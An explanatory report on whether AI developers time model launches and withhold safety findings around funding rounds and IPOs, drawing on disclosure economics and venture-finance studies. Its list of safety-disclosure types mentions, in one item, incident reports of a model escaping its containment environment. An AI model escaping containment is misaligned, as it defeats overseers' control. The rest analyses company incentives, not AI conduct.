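# How fundraising and valuation cycles shape the timing of AI releases and safety disclosures

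## How do AI companies raise money, and what do they tell the public about safety?

Companies that build large AI models raise money by selling shares at a price set for each sale. They also decide, within limits, when to release a new model and when to publish what they know about its dangers. A strong model can raise the share price, and a safety failure can lower it. This leads to the suspicion that companies release models early, ahead of a sale, and hold back bad safety news until the sale is over. Testing that suspicion requires knowing how share sales work, especially when the price becomes final.

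### Selling shares

A funding round is a sale of new shares by a private company to investors it has chosen, at a valuation on which both sides agree. The valuation is the price that the sale puts on the whole company, and the cash goes to the company. In February 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion "pre-money", which means before counting the new cash. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) added that more investors would probably join. When the round closed on 31 March, OpenAI (2026) had commitments of $122 billion. Adding the new money to the pre-money valuation gives the post-money valuation:

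$730 billion + $122 billion = $852 billion

The new investors' stake is their investment divided by the post-money valuation, here about 14 percent. Headlines often give a valuation without labeling it pre-money or post-money, so a single round can seem to have two valuations.

OpenAI did not receive all of the $122 billion up front. Amazon had promised $50 billion, but GeekWire, a technology news site that went through the securities filings, found that only $15 billion of it was due by 31 March. The other $35 billion is a conditional tranche, or portion, of the investment. Amazon may buy the remaining shares whenever it likes, but it must buy them if OpenAI lists on the stock market or if a milestone is met. The public version of the contract does not define the milestone, though Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes it as technological.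 If neither event has occurred by the end of 2028, the obligation lapses. The two companies had therefore settled the share price, but not whether or when Amazon would pay the rest. A later model could have a large effect on whether and when a tranche like this is paid without changing the valuation.

In a tender offer, a buyer offers to purchase shares from existing holders, such as employees, at a set price and within a set period. The buyer may be an outside investor or the company itself, but in both cases the money goes to the holders who sell, and the company raises nothing. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was preparing such an offer for some of its staff in early February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026). The company was also negotiating a funding round at that valuation, so the same figure affected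 both its fundraising and what employees would be paid for their shares.

An initial public offering, or IPO, is the first sale of a company's shares to the general public. The money can go to both the company and its earlier shareholders. In Anthropic's November 2026 IPO, the company sold about 956 million new shares at $83 each, and existing shareholders sold about 24 million more at the same price (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion before the banks' fees, with $79.4 billion going to the company and just under $2 billion to the existing shareholders.

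The sums are very large even by stock market standards. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026, while it was still private. In June, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had bought his AI developer xAI earlier in the year, raised $75 billion in its IPO. *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* (Michigan Public, 2026) gives the previous record as Saudi Aramco's $29.4 billion in 2019. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sale of about $81 billion in shares in November valued the company at $1.5 trillion, compared with $1.77 trillion for SpaceX.

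### From first talks to first trade

A private funding round begins with talks between the company and investors. If the talks go well, they agree on terms, usually in a short, mostly non-binding document called a term sheet. Lawyers then draft the contracts, the parties sign, and the company announces the deal. Outsiders can be sure only of the announcement date, though the earlier dates sometimes leak.

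On 7 January 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new investment. Fintech News, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had already signed a term sheet at that valuation. By the time the round was announced on 12 February, it had grown to $30 billion, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) gives the valuation as $380 billion including the money raised. The round had tripled in five weeks while the pre-money valuation stayed at $350 billion.

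The pricing date is the day the parties agree on the price of a share sale. In a private round, it can fall weeks before the announcement, so a launch that looks suspiciously close to the announcement may have come too late to affect the price. Investors in Anthropic, for example, were discussing a valuation of $350 billion by early January. If a company in its position had released an impressive model on 1 February, eleven days before announcing the round, the launch could have attracted more buyers. It could not have produced the price unless investors had known about the model in January, and investors do sometimes see models before release. Similarly, OpenAI's announcement of its spring round on 31 March praised GPT-5.4 as "recently launched", but the investors who supplied $110 billion of the money had accepted the price more than a month earlier.

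Good news mostly affects the price before the terms are agreed, but bad news can still undo a deal for some time afterwards. Investors can usually walk away or ask for a lower price until the contracts bind them, so a company that has agreed on terms still has good reason to fear a scandal before the money arrives. If some of the money is due in a later tranche, that risk may last for years.

An IPO follows a more public timetable. The company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, but it may first submit a draft for private review. Anthropic submitted a draft on 1 June 2026 and told the public only that it had done so (Anthropic, 2026). Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company that uses private review must still publish its registration statement and the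 earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the series of meetings at which the company and its banks present the shares to large investors. According to the accounting firm KPMG, the SEC kept this requirement when it later loosened other parts of the procedure.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October with the share price left blank. The road show opened 15 days later, on 10 November, and Anthropic (2026) then gave an expected range of $70 to $78 a share. On 18 November the company set the price at $83, with trading due to start the next morning. The regulator had a draft for 21 weeks before the filing became public, and the public had 23 days to read it before the price was set. The final price was above the expected range, which also shows that an IPO's price can respond to news until very late, while a private round's price may not.

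Once an IPO is priced, later changes in the share price don't affect how much the company raises from it. SpaceX sold its shares at $135. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) reported that they closed 19 percent higher on the first day. That gain, roughly $14 billion on the shares sold, went to the investors who had bought in the offering. If bad news had broken that morning instead, those investors would have borne the loss, at least at first. A company still cares about its share price after the IPO, since it may sell more stock later and its employees hold plenty. The IPO price can also apply to stock sold outside the public offering. According to Oreskovic, seven of Anthropic's business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy a further $26 billion of stock at the IPO price.

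### What companies publish about safety

A model's launch date is the day it becomes available outside the company. A restricted launch opens the model to chosen users, and a general launch opens it to anyone. The two can be some time apart, so anyone counting launches has to state which kind they are counting.

"Safety disclosure" covers any public statement of a model's risks, a safety incident, a test result or a change in safety policy. In practice these statements take a handful of forms:

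- A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards. It normally comes out with the launch.
- A risk report takes a wider view, often across several models, and estimates how much danger remains once the safeguards are in place.
- An incident report describes something that went wrong, such as a break-in, a serious misuse or a model getting out of the environment meant to contain it.
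- A policy change alters the rules that a company has published for itself, for instance the test results that would lead it to hold a model back.
- Risk factors are the section of a securities filing that lists what could make the investment lose value.

System cards, risk reports and safety policies began as voluntary practices and remain voluntary in most places. Some American states now require the largest developers to publish certain safety documents and to report serious incidents to the government, though those incident reports may not become public. Even when disclosure is required, companies usually have considerable choice over how much detail to give and when to give it.

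A company that wants to list its shares in the United States must disclose risk factors, and the duties differ at each earlier stage of fundraising. Anthropic's filing devotes about 90 pages to risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It warns that the company's own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Few voluntary documents are as blunt. But a risk factor mostly describes what might happen, and it need not state whether some version of it has already happened or when the company found out.

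That missing date is needed to calculate the disclosure lag, the time between when a company learns of a problem and when it tells the public. If engineers discover on 1 March that a safeguard has failed and the company discloses it on 20 April, the lag is 50 days. Some lag is reasonable, because investigation takes time and announcing a security hole before fixing it would help attackers.

### Two claims and how to test them

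The suspicion about fundraising contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that companies bring launches forward to get a better price for their shares, so launches cluster around share sales. The second is that a company that learns of a safety problem before a sale withholds the news until afterwards.

Fundraising, releases and safety warnings can easily coincide, as they did in early June 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes a fortnight in which both companies submitted confidential drafts for an IPO and published grave warnings about AI, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. The article also places an OpenAI launch in "the same stretch", but GPT-5.5 had come out in late April. Fable 5 did not come out just before a pricing date either. Anthropic had closed a $65 billion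 round about a week before submitting its draft, and its IPO pricing was more than five months away. The launch may still have helped the listing, but it is weak evidence that anyone moved a date to improve a price.

Launches will also often fall near pricing dates by chance. Suppose a company has three pricing dates and eight launches a year, and a launch counts as suspicious if it falls in the 30 days before a pricing date. Those windows cover 90 days, about a quarter of the year. If the launches were timed at random, two of the eight would fall in a window on average, and there would be about a 90 percent chance that at least one did. A single launch shortly before a pricing date is therefore almost no evidence of deliberate timing, and companies that raise money more often will look more suspicious simply because they have more pricing dates.

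Launches would appear to cluster around fundraising if companies released models more often than usual before pricing dates, across many rounds and several companies. The case would be weaker if launches followed the end of training or a rival's release, regardless of the company's finances. Even if launches do cluster, the fundraising might not have caused the timing, since a company may choose to raise money because it has a strong model nearly ready. An internal message or sworn testimony that a company moved a launch to suit a funding round would be stronger evidence than the dates alone.

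The strongest evidence of delay would be that companies take longer to disclose problems they discover shortly before a pricing date than similar problems they discover at other times, and that they disclose them soon after the sale. Similar lags throughout the year would count against the claim, as would a company publishing damaging findings before its price was set. General warnings like those of June 2026 provide little evidence either way, because they concern where the technology is heading and aren't tied to a particular discovery from which to measure a lag. Lags are also much harder to establish than launch dates. The day a company learned of a problem usually becomes public only through a court case, a regulator, a leak or the company's own later account, and the lag can't be measured for problems that never become public. In private rounds, a company may tell its investors about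 a problem but not the public, in which case the lag would be real even though the investors had paid a fully informed price.

The two claims lead to opposite predictions about when a company will publish a system card. The card contains bad news, which the company might want to postpone, but it normally comes out with the launch, which the company might want to hurry. A developer that rushed out a model before a funding round and published an honest card with it would be publishing safety information earlier.

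## Why would a company time its launches and its bad news around a share sale?

When a company raises money by selling new shares, the share price determines how much of the company the new investors receive. Suppose a developer raises $40 billion. At a pre-money valuation of $500 billion, the new investors receive 40/540 of the company, or 7.4 percent. At $400 billion, they receive 40/440, or 9.1 percent. If the company is really worth $500 billion before the new cash, selling at the lower valuation costs existing shareholders about $9 billion. They don't get that back when the price recovers, because the new investors keep their shares. A launch that raises the valuation before the shares are priced can therefore be worth billions to existing shareholders, even if the excitement fades within a month.

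When a company sells only a small stake, hiding bad news shifts little of the loss to new investors. Suppose the company has found a safety flaw that cuts its value to $400 billion, and investors who don't know about it pay the $500 billion price. They spend $40 billion on 7.4 percent of a company that is worth $440 billion including their cash, so their stake is worth $32.6 billion. They absorb $7.4 billion of the loss, and the existing shareholders bear the other $92.6 billion. Employees selling in a tender offer have a stronger motive to hide the flaw, since each share they sell brings 25 percent more than it would if buyers knew.

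### How investors read silence

These tactics don't work if investors assume that a company that stays silent is hiding bad news. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom both argued in 1981 that investors should assume this. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with an investor at a presentation for a new share offering, where the officers show audited accounts, an earnings forecast and "an impressive demonstration of its new technology". A sensible investor would wonder what the officers left out.

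Smith explains the argument with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will guess that a silent student has a 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their average. Once they do, the guess for a silent student falls to 2.45, which leads the next group to reveal theirs, and so on down to the bottom. Economists call this unravelling. By the same logic, a developer with mildly worrying test results would publish them so that investors didn't assume its results were terrible.

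Unravelling depends on disclosure being truthful and free, and on investors knowing that the company has something to disclose. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if disclosure has a cost, companies with low values stay silent. Suppose a company's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and disclosure costs c. A company discloses only if its value exceeds the price of a silent company by at least c. If every company below a threshold T stays silent, the average silent company is worth T/2, so the threshold satisfies T − c = T/2, or T = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, the bottom fifth of companies stay silent. Safety disclosures can carry costs of this kind, since details of a broken safeguard help attackers and sometimes rivals. But investors in Verrecchia's model know that a silent company is withholding information, so they pay only 0.1 for the company, which is the average value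 of those that stay silent.

Companies can withhold bad news even when disclosure is free, because outsiders often can't tell whether they have found anything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would move the share price without changing future earnings. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed the same idea. In their model, a company learns its value only with some probability. If it learns nothing, it can't prove that, so a company with bad news can stay quiet and pass for one with no news.

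With values again spread evenly from 0 to 1, let t be the value below which an informed company stays silent. Investors who hear nothing may be facing an uninformed company, which has probability 1 − p and an average value of 1/2. Or they may be facing an informed company with a value below t, which has probability pt and an average value of t/2. The price of a silent company is the weighted average of the two:

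price of silence = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

A company whose value is exactly t gets the same price whether it speaks or not, so the price of silence must equal t. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives:

pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0

The positive solution is t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), which produces the following values.

| Chance that the company is informed (p) | Silence threshold, and price of a silent company (t) | Share of silent companies that are hiding something |
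|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.80 | 0.31 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 78% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Suppose a developer privately discovers a safety problem that reduces its value to 0.1. If investors think there is an 80 percent chance that it would know about such a problem, it can stay silent and sell at 0.31, about three times its worth. A developer that has found nothing also sells at 0.31, although it is worth 0.5 on average. Investors as a group lose nothing, because what they overpay for companies hiding problems is offset by what they underpay for honest companies with no news. Those honest companies bear the loss, and the lower price does not protect people using the flawed model.

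The chance p varies with the type of news. Developers normally publish a system card at launch, so outsiders know that test results exist, and leaving them out would look bad. When an engineer notices that a safeguard has failed, outsiders aren't expecting an announcement. Smith makes a similar point about drug companies, whose trial results arrive at times that outsiders can't predict. If Dye's reasoning applies to AI developers, they should conceal unscheduled discoveries most often, and a developer known for constant testing should find it harder to stay quiet than one known for testing little.

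### From silence to delay

Dye's model explains why a company would withhold bad news before a share sale, but not why it would disclose the news afterwards. Later disclosure makes sense only if staying silent carries a continuing risk, such as a leak or a lawsuit. Before the pricing date, the gain from a higher share price may outweigh that risk. Afterwards, most of the gain is gone but the risk remains, so disclosure becomes the better choice. The prediction is weaker for a company that raises money every few months, because it is nearly always approaching another pricing date and may never have a good time to disclose.

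Bad news can also come out in bunches for reasons unrelated to fundraising. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) adds time to Dye's model. A manager may or may not have learned something about the company, and the market will later receive outside news about the company's value. A manager with fairly good news has a reason to wait, because disclosure is irreversible and the outside news might lift a silent company's price even higher than disclosure would. In a summary for a Harvard Law School forum, Acharya describes a possible "information blackout" before the outside news, in which companies volunteer nothing.

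Bad outside news can lead a silent developer to disclose its own problem. Suppose the developer sells at 0.31 but privately knows that it is worth 0.25. Then a rival's model causes a scandal, and investors mark every silent developer down to 0.20. If the developer's own value hasn't changed, it now gains by revealing its problem, which is smaller than investors fear. Good outside news has the opposite effect because it raises the price investors will pay for a silent developer. Kwon had already pointed to disclosure after bad news as a sign of withholding: investors learn the bad news independently, and managers then produce information showing that things are less bad.

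The model of Acharya and colleagues produces clusters of bad news even though it includes no share sale, so a safety admission a week after a funding round may be a response to a rival's accident or a regulator's report.

### Reasons to launch early

Investors rarely give young companies all the money they need at once. *Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* defines staged financing as supplying only enough cash for a company to reach its next milestone. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, explains staging as a way for investors to monitor companies that are hard to judge from outside, and finds that investors monitored companies more often when they spent heavily on research and owned few physical assets. Large AI developers own or rent a lot of hardware, but much of their value lies in models and staff, which are hard to appraise.

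When investors provide money in stages, a company has to secure the next round before its cash runs out. A company with $20 billion in the bank that spends $2.5 billion a month has eight months left. If a funding round takes three months to negotiate, the company needs something impressive to show by month five, even if the model would be better in month seven. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) showed that when investors can abandon a project between stages, the entrepreneur has a reason to engage in "window dressing", or making short-term results look better than they are. Securities that convert into shares can remove that reason, because flattering results also make investors more likely to convert and take a larger part of the company.

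Short stages don't necessarily produce more manipulation overall, though. *Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing (2015)* finds that two short rounds of finance can produce either more or less manipulation in total than a single long one. A developer can also window-dress without a public launch, by showing an unfinished model to a few investors under a confidentiality agreement. This gives them much of the same evidence without committing the company to serve millions of users. Fundraising should pull a launch forward mainly when investors want proof of demand that a private demonstration can't give, such as sales or user numbers.

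Competition could produce early launches with no help from investors. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms whose AI systems improve the longer they work on them, at a diminishing rate. Releasing a weaker system does more harm to society, and the firms ignore that harm. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. A firm's payoff is:

discounting for delay × quality at release × market share

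In Qi's worked example, the first firm to release gets 70 percent of the market, the discount rate is 10 percent per unit of time, and quality after time t is 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is perfect. A firm with no rival would release at time 2.40, when further improvement no longer makes up for the wait. The best time for society is slightly later, at 2.64. When two firms compete, the first releases at 0.38, with quality at about 0.32, compared with 0.91 for the lone firm. Rivalry accounts for nearly all of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64, and the firms' indifference to harm accounts for the rest.

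Qi therefore expects releases to cluster, and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released frontier models. Qi says the four releases came within six days, but the dates listed in the paper run from 12 to 24 November. The prediction that firms will release at the same time is also weaker than the prediction that they will release early. In the paper's numerical example, a firm that releases alongside its rival at time 0.38 earns about 0.15, while one that lets its rival go first and follows at time 2.40 earns about 0.21. The second firm would therefore do better to wait, and the two launches would be far apart.

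Even so, the race to be first is a serious rival explanation for any launch near a funding round. Fundraising and the race could also work together. If investors reward whichever company is ahead, leading is worth more, and in Qi's model a larger reward for leading means an earlier release. Raising the leader's share from 70 to 80 percent moves the release time from 0.38 to about 0.20.

### Buhai's model of patches, pivots and quiet spells

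*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) tries to explain why many developers seem to go quiet, release a run of small updates, go quiet again and then release a major new model. In the paper's model, a company privately observes its technical and reputational state, which drifts up and down at random. The public learns about that state only through noisy performance and safety results, and the company controls how often those appear.

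It has two ways to change its state. A patch, such as a fine-tune or a price cut, is cheap and easy to reverse. A pivot, such as a new base model, costs more and is harder to undo. The company waits while its state stays between two limits. If the state falls to the lower limit, the company patches and jumps to one target level, and if it rises to the upper limit, the company pivots and jumps to another. Each limit lies where waiting is worth exactly as much as jumping:

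value at the limit = value at the target − cost of the change

Near those limits, the company in Buhai's model stops publishing for a short, announced period. Outsiders can see the pause and know the rule behind it, so they learn nothing new from the silence. In Dye's model, by contrast, a silent company can hide among others that have nothing to report. Real developers seldom publish such a rule, so outsiders could easily mistake ordinary release preparations for concealment, or the reverse.

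Buhai derives five predictions that researchers could test with developers' own model cards, release notes and incident reports:

- Publications become rarer before a major release, and the spread of reported results narrows. Both jump at the release.
- Performance after updates settles around two levels, one for patches and one for pivots.
- Debt doesn't affect the timing of patches that are easy to reverse.
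- Patches bunch together after a major release but not before it.
- The deeper the silence before a release, the sharper the jump in customers once confidence is high enough.

The paper specifies the statistical tests but doesn't run them. The first prediction bears directly on safety disclosure. If developers publish less before any big launch, and big launches happen to precede funding rounds, the number of safety publications will fall before funding rounds even if no developer is hiding bad news.

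The only financing in the model is debt. The company owes fixed payments forever, and its shareholders can default and hand the company to the lenders. Buhai finds that debt can delay pivots but does not affect easily reversed patches. The loss from this distortion is at most the expected cost to a new owner of making the hardest-to-reverse change after a default, discounted to the present. If that change would cost $10 billion and default were certain in five years, a 10 percent discount rate would cap the loss at about $6 billion.

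Postponement is the opposite of the suspected effect of fundraising, but this result can't settle the matter. Buhai measures the effects of debt against an undistorted benchmark, a company financed entirely by shares. That company never sells new shares, so it has no pricing date and its shareholders face no dilution. The largest AI developers have raised much of their money by selling new shares, and the model doesn't address whether an upcoming sale would speed up a pivot.

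### What works against concealment

Companies that expect to raise money again have a reason to be honest. The developer in the earlier example gained $7.4 billion by selling shares at a $500 billion valuation when it was worth $400 billion. If investors discover this and value it at only $300 billion in the next $40 billion sale, they get 11.8 percent of a company worth $440 billion including the new cash. That sale costs the other shareholders about $12 billion, more than the concealment gained. This reason is weaker if the company doesn't expect to raise money again or doubts that anyone will find out. Smith lists reputation and fear of lawsuits among the reasons managers disclose bad news more often than the simple models predict.

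Legal liability gives companies more reason to disclose, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that companies with a duty to disclose still weigh the pros and cons of obeying it, so their behavior depends on factors such as the size of the damages they might pay.

Leaks are harder for a company to plan around, partly because investors can't always tell true ones from false ones. Guttman, Kremer and a colleague (2024) model a manager who must decide whether to disclose before seeing outside news that may be real or fake. The news is more likely to be accurate when the manager has information. An informed manager discloses good values and hides bad ones, as in Dye's model, but discloses values in between only some of the time. If AI companies behave this way, one developer could disclose a moderately bad finding while another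 hides the same finding, and neither choice would reveal much about their motives.

Large investors can also test a model themselves before they buy, and some of them supply the developer's chips or computing power and may hear of trouble early. Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, studies a sale by sealed bids in which each investor has some chance of finding out whether the company has received information. The more likely investors are to find out, the less the company withholds. But the expected sale price falls when each investor's chance of being informed rises from a low level, because bidders worry that they will win only when better-informed rivals have held back. Once that chance is already high, a further increase raises the price. A developer may therefore get a higher price by letting every serious bidder examine its safety records than by letting only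 a few do so.

Similar worries arise in an IPO, where many buyers can't examine the company at all. In *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading*, disclosure reassures buyers who fear that better-informed investors will take the good offerings and leave them the bad ones, but selective silence can still raise the expected price.

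## What does research on venture finance and share offerings find?

In theory, a seller with bad news will often keep quiet until the sale is over. Venture capitalists are a good group to study for this behavior because they raise money as well as invest it. A venture capital firm raises each fund from pension funds and other institutions. A fund usually lasts about ten years, but the firm needs a new one every three to six years to stay in business. It therefore still holds many unsold startups when it raises the next fund, and investors depend heavily on what it reports about them. Keeping a failing startup going for a few more months can make the firm's record look better than it is.

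### Failures that wait for the new fund

Chakraborty and Ewens (2018), in *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay*, compared how often venture capitalists wrote off startups before and after closing a new fund. After closing, write-offs doubled and firms put more cash into their weaker startups. Delaying write-offs cost investors in the old fund money.

Startups often fail several years after a fund first backs them, around the time the venture capital firm raises its next fund, so failures could rise then even if nobody was hiding anything. Chakraborty and Ewens's online appendix, which covers 609 venture capital firms, 1,118 funds and 3,936 startups, accounts for this by allowing the failure rate to differ for each year of a fund's life. With this adjustment, the write-off rate is about 30 percent higher after the new fund closes (coefficient 0.264; e^0.264 = 1.30). Excluding funds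 raised three to four years after a firm's previous fund puts the increase at about 40 percent. Both estimates are well short of a doubling and are safer to use.

Write-offs rose by about 42 percent among firms that raised another fund but hardly changed at a comparable date among firms that never did. The difference between the two groups falls just short of the usual standards of statistical significance.

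The failure dates are also imprecise. Chakraborty and Ewens took them from a venture capital database or from the last annual fee a startup paid to Delaware or California. The dates are off by six months on average and are probably too late more often than too early, so some failures that seem to follow a closing may have come before it. Moving the least precise dates six months earlier did not change the results.

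Chakraborty and Ewens also reject two other explanations, that managers might prefer to release bad news in a batch and that a new fund might leave them too little time for the old startups. Results in the appendix fit poorly with both. Most startups have several investors. When all of a startup's investors were at the same stage, either still raising money or finished, write-offs rose by about 73 percent after closing. When the investors were at different stages, the rise was only 4 percent and indistinguishable from zero. A busy manager would presumably neglect both kinds of startup. The increase also lasted about two years, longer than it should take to clear out a batch of old failures.

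The difference likely arises because an investor who isn't raising money gains nothing from keeping a failing startup alive. *Empirical Essays on Price Discovery Through Venture Capital Investments*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis, similarly finds that new co-investors reduce misreporting by venture funds. About half of the reduction occurs while the fund's managers are raising money.

### Do investors see through flattering reports?

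A fund manager can also overstate the value of startups that are still operating. Fortune's *Private equity’s fundraising spin* (2013) described Oxford research on 761 funds backed by CalPERS, the California public employees' pension fund. Managers generally valued their holdings conservatively but inflated their performance figures while raising money.

In *Interim Fund Performance and Fundraising in Private Equity*, Barber and Yasuda (2015) studied 450 venture funds and 425 buyout funds, which buy established companies. They ranked each fund every quarter against others that had started in the same year. Managers had a lot to gain from a high rank, since those with a venture fund in the top 25% raised a new fund at 4.5 times the rate of those in the bottom 25%. For buyout funds, the figure was 5.7 times. Ranks peaked around fundraising. Venture funds stood 6.2 percentile points above their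 own lifetime average in the quarter when fundraising ended, and buyout funds stood 6.9 points above theirs three quarters before it ended.

Much of this peak in rank is legitimate, because managers sold a successful company, which raised their rank, and then began raising money. To find inflated valuations, Barber and Yasuda looked at managers who had sold little. Among these, ranks peaked only for small, young firms without a past success, and only those firms marked down their holdings unusually often afterwards. Established firms seem to have avoided inflating their valuations because they had too much reputation to lose.

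Reputation may not prevent delay, however. In Chakraborty and Ewens's data, write-offs rose after closing by about 7 percent for a firm's first fund and 48 percent for later funds, though the difference is only weakly significant. This is possibly because an inflated valuation looks bad when the company sells for less, while a late write-off can be mistaken for patience.

In *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2016) doubt that inflated valuations fool many investors. They studied 2,071 funds using records kept by investors rather than managers. On average, funds whose managers raised a successor kept beating the stock market afterwards, which suggests their earlier valuations weren't inflated. Where managers never raised another fund, returns improved around the time of their last attempt and then fell behind the market. Managers were roughly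 8 to 12 percentage points less likely to have raised a successor if their fund's performance later dropped, which is a sign of generous valuations. Managers of the best funds seem to have understated their values.

The data don't record failed attempts to raise a fund, so Brown and colleagues assume that these attempts took place about three years before an old fund's final report. Some of the funds that did badly afterwards may have been unlucky rather than dishonest.

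Brown and colleagues also suggest that write-offs may come late for other reasons: managers learn over time which startups are hopeless, and they may give their best efforts to the new fund once it exists. Adjusting for the age of the fund answers part of this objection, but it can't rule out that managers lose interest in old startups because a new fund has opened. Loss of interest would not explain, however, why the rise nearly disappears when the other investors are at a different stage. The evidence for delay is fairly good, and better than the evidence that inflated valuations help managers raise money. Investors can discount a report that seems too optimistic without knowing which startup has failed.

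### Faster launches and louder companies

There is less evidence on whether raising money brings product launches forward. In *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, Hellmann and Puri (2000) used hand-collected data to compare high-tech startups in Silicon Valley. Those with venture capital took significantly less time to bring a product to market, especially if they were innovators rather than imitators.

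Investors may have chosen startups that were closer to having a product. Venture capital also pays for engineers, so a startup might launch sooner because it has more staff, without any pressure to impress the next investor. The study supports the idea that finance affects how quickly startups reach the market, but it can't show that companies time the launch of a finished product to suit a funding round or pricing date.

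In *Earnings Management and the Long-Run Market Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1998), Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and T. J. Wong sorted companies by how aggressively they had used accruals in the year of their IPO. Accruals are the part of reported profit that has not yet arrived as cash, and managers have some discretion over them. Over the three years after the IPO year, shares in the most aggressive quarter of companies returned about 20 percent less than those in the most conservative quarter. Buyers apparently trusted the flattering profit figures. However, fast-growing companies can have high accruals for legitimate reasons, and may disappoint investors for reasons unrelated to their accounts.

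Companies may also disclose more when they are about to sell shares. Mark Lang and Russell Lundholm (2000), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings*, studied listed companies selling additional stock. Disclosure rose sharply from about six months before the offering, mostly in the categories where managers had the most choice. Companies that had increased their disclosure had larger price falls when they announced the offering, and their shares continued to do badly, unlike those of companies that had disclosed at a steady rate. Managers may have had ordinary reasons to say more, but the later losses suggest that some of the extra disclosure was hype. A count of publications can therefore be misleading, because a company can publish more before a sale and still leave out its worst finding.

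In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, S. P. Kothari, Susan Shu and Peter Wysocki (2009) found that share prices moved more on bad news than on good news in dividend changes and managers' earnings forecasts. This could be because managers release good news early and accumulate bad news until they have to release it. But investors might react more strongly to bad news even when it arrives promptly, and the researchers did not observe when managers learned it. The study also concerns disclosure in general rather than disclosure before share sales.

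### Financial pressure and physical safety

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) linked workplace injuries to stock analysts' profit forecasts. It compared companies that met the forecast exactly, or beat it by a cent or two per share, with companies that missed it or beat it comfortably. Companies in the first group have often strained to reach the forecast.

Caskey and Ozel studied 868 companies from 2002 to 2011, using more than 35,000 annual workplace records, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. The median workplace had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees when its parent company had just met the earnings forecast, and 3.69 otherwise. In their own summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), they put the difference at roughly 12 percent.

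Among companies that just met forecasts, injuries were higher at those that got more output from each worker or cut discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. Company accounts don't list safety spending separately, so the effect of cutting it is partly a guess. Companies that just meet forecasts may also differ from others in unmeasured ways. But the link between just meeting forecasts and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries raised insurance costs more, and at companies with many government contracts. This pattern is consistent with managers neglecting safety mainly when they had little to lose by it.

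Debt seems to have a similar effect on product safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, had more frequent and more severe recalls. Bad management might cause both heavy debt and faulty products, so they also studied two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries, which individual managers could hardly have caused. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, however, because they include only faults that a company or regulator has acted on, and a company that hides its faults will have fewer recalls.

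Later studies have extended the earnings result. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2022 study in which US companies released 15 percent more toxic material in quarters when their earnings were close to the forecast than in quarters when earnings were far above or below it. In another study, from 2023, injury rates were 10 percent higher at companies under attack from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls.

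Other findings suggest the opposite. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, particularly where internal governance is weak. Their managers are also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. UCLA Anderson Review reports research from 2020 that found safety improved at listed companies in the two years after private equity firms bought them. It suggests that the new owners wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyers.

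These results can be reconciled. Managers have a reason to cut corners for a few months when a target is just within reach, and a reason to fix problems when outsiders keep watching or when they expect an inspection. An approaching share sale can create both incentives, so it could improve or worsen safety, depending on how closely buyers examine the company.

### Applying the findings to AI developers

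Sellers choose when to sell, and this is the finding that applies most easily to AI developers. Fund managers sought money after a good exit, which makes it more plausible that AI developers time funding rounds to suit their launches, rather than timing launches to suit their funding rounds.

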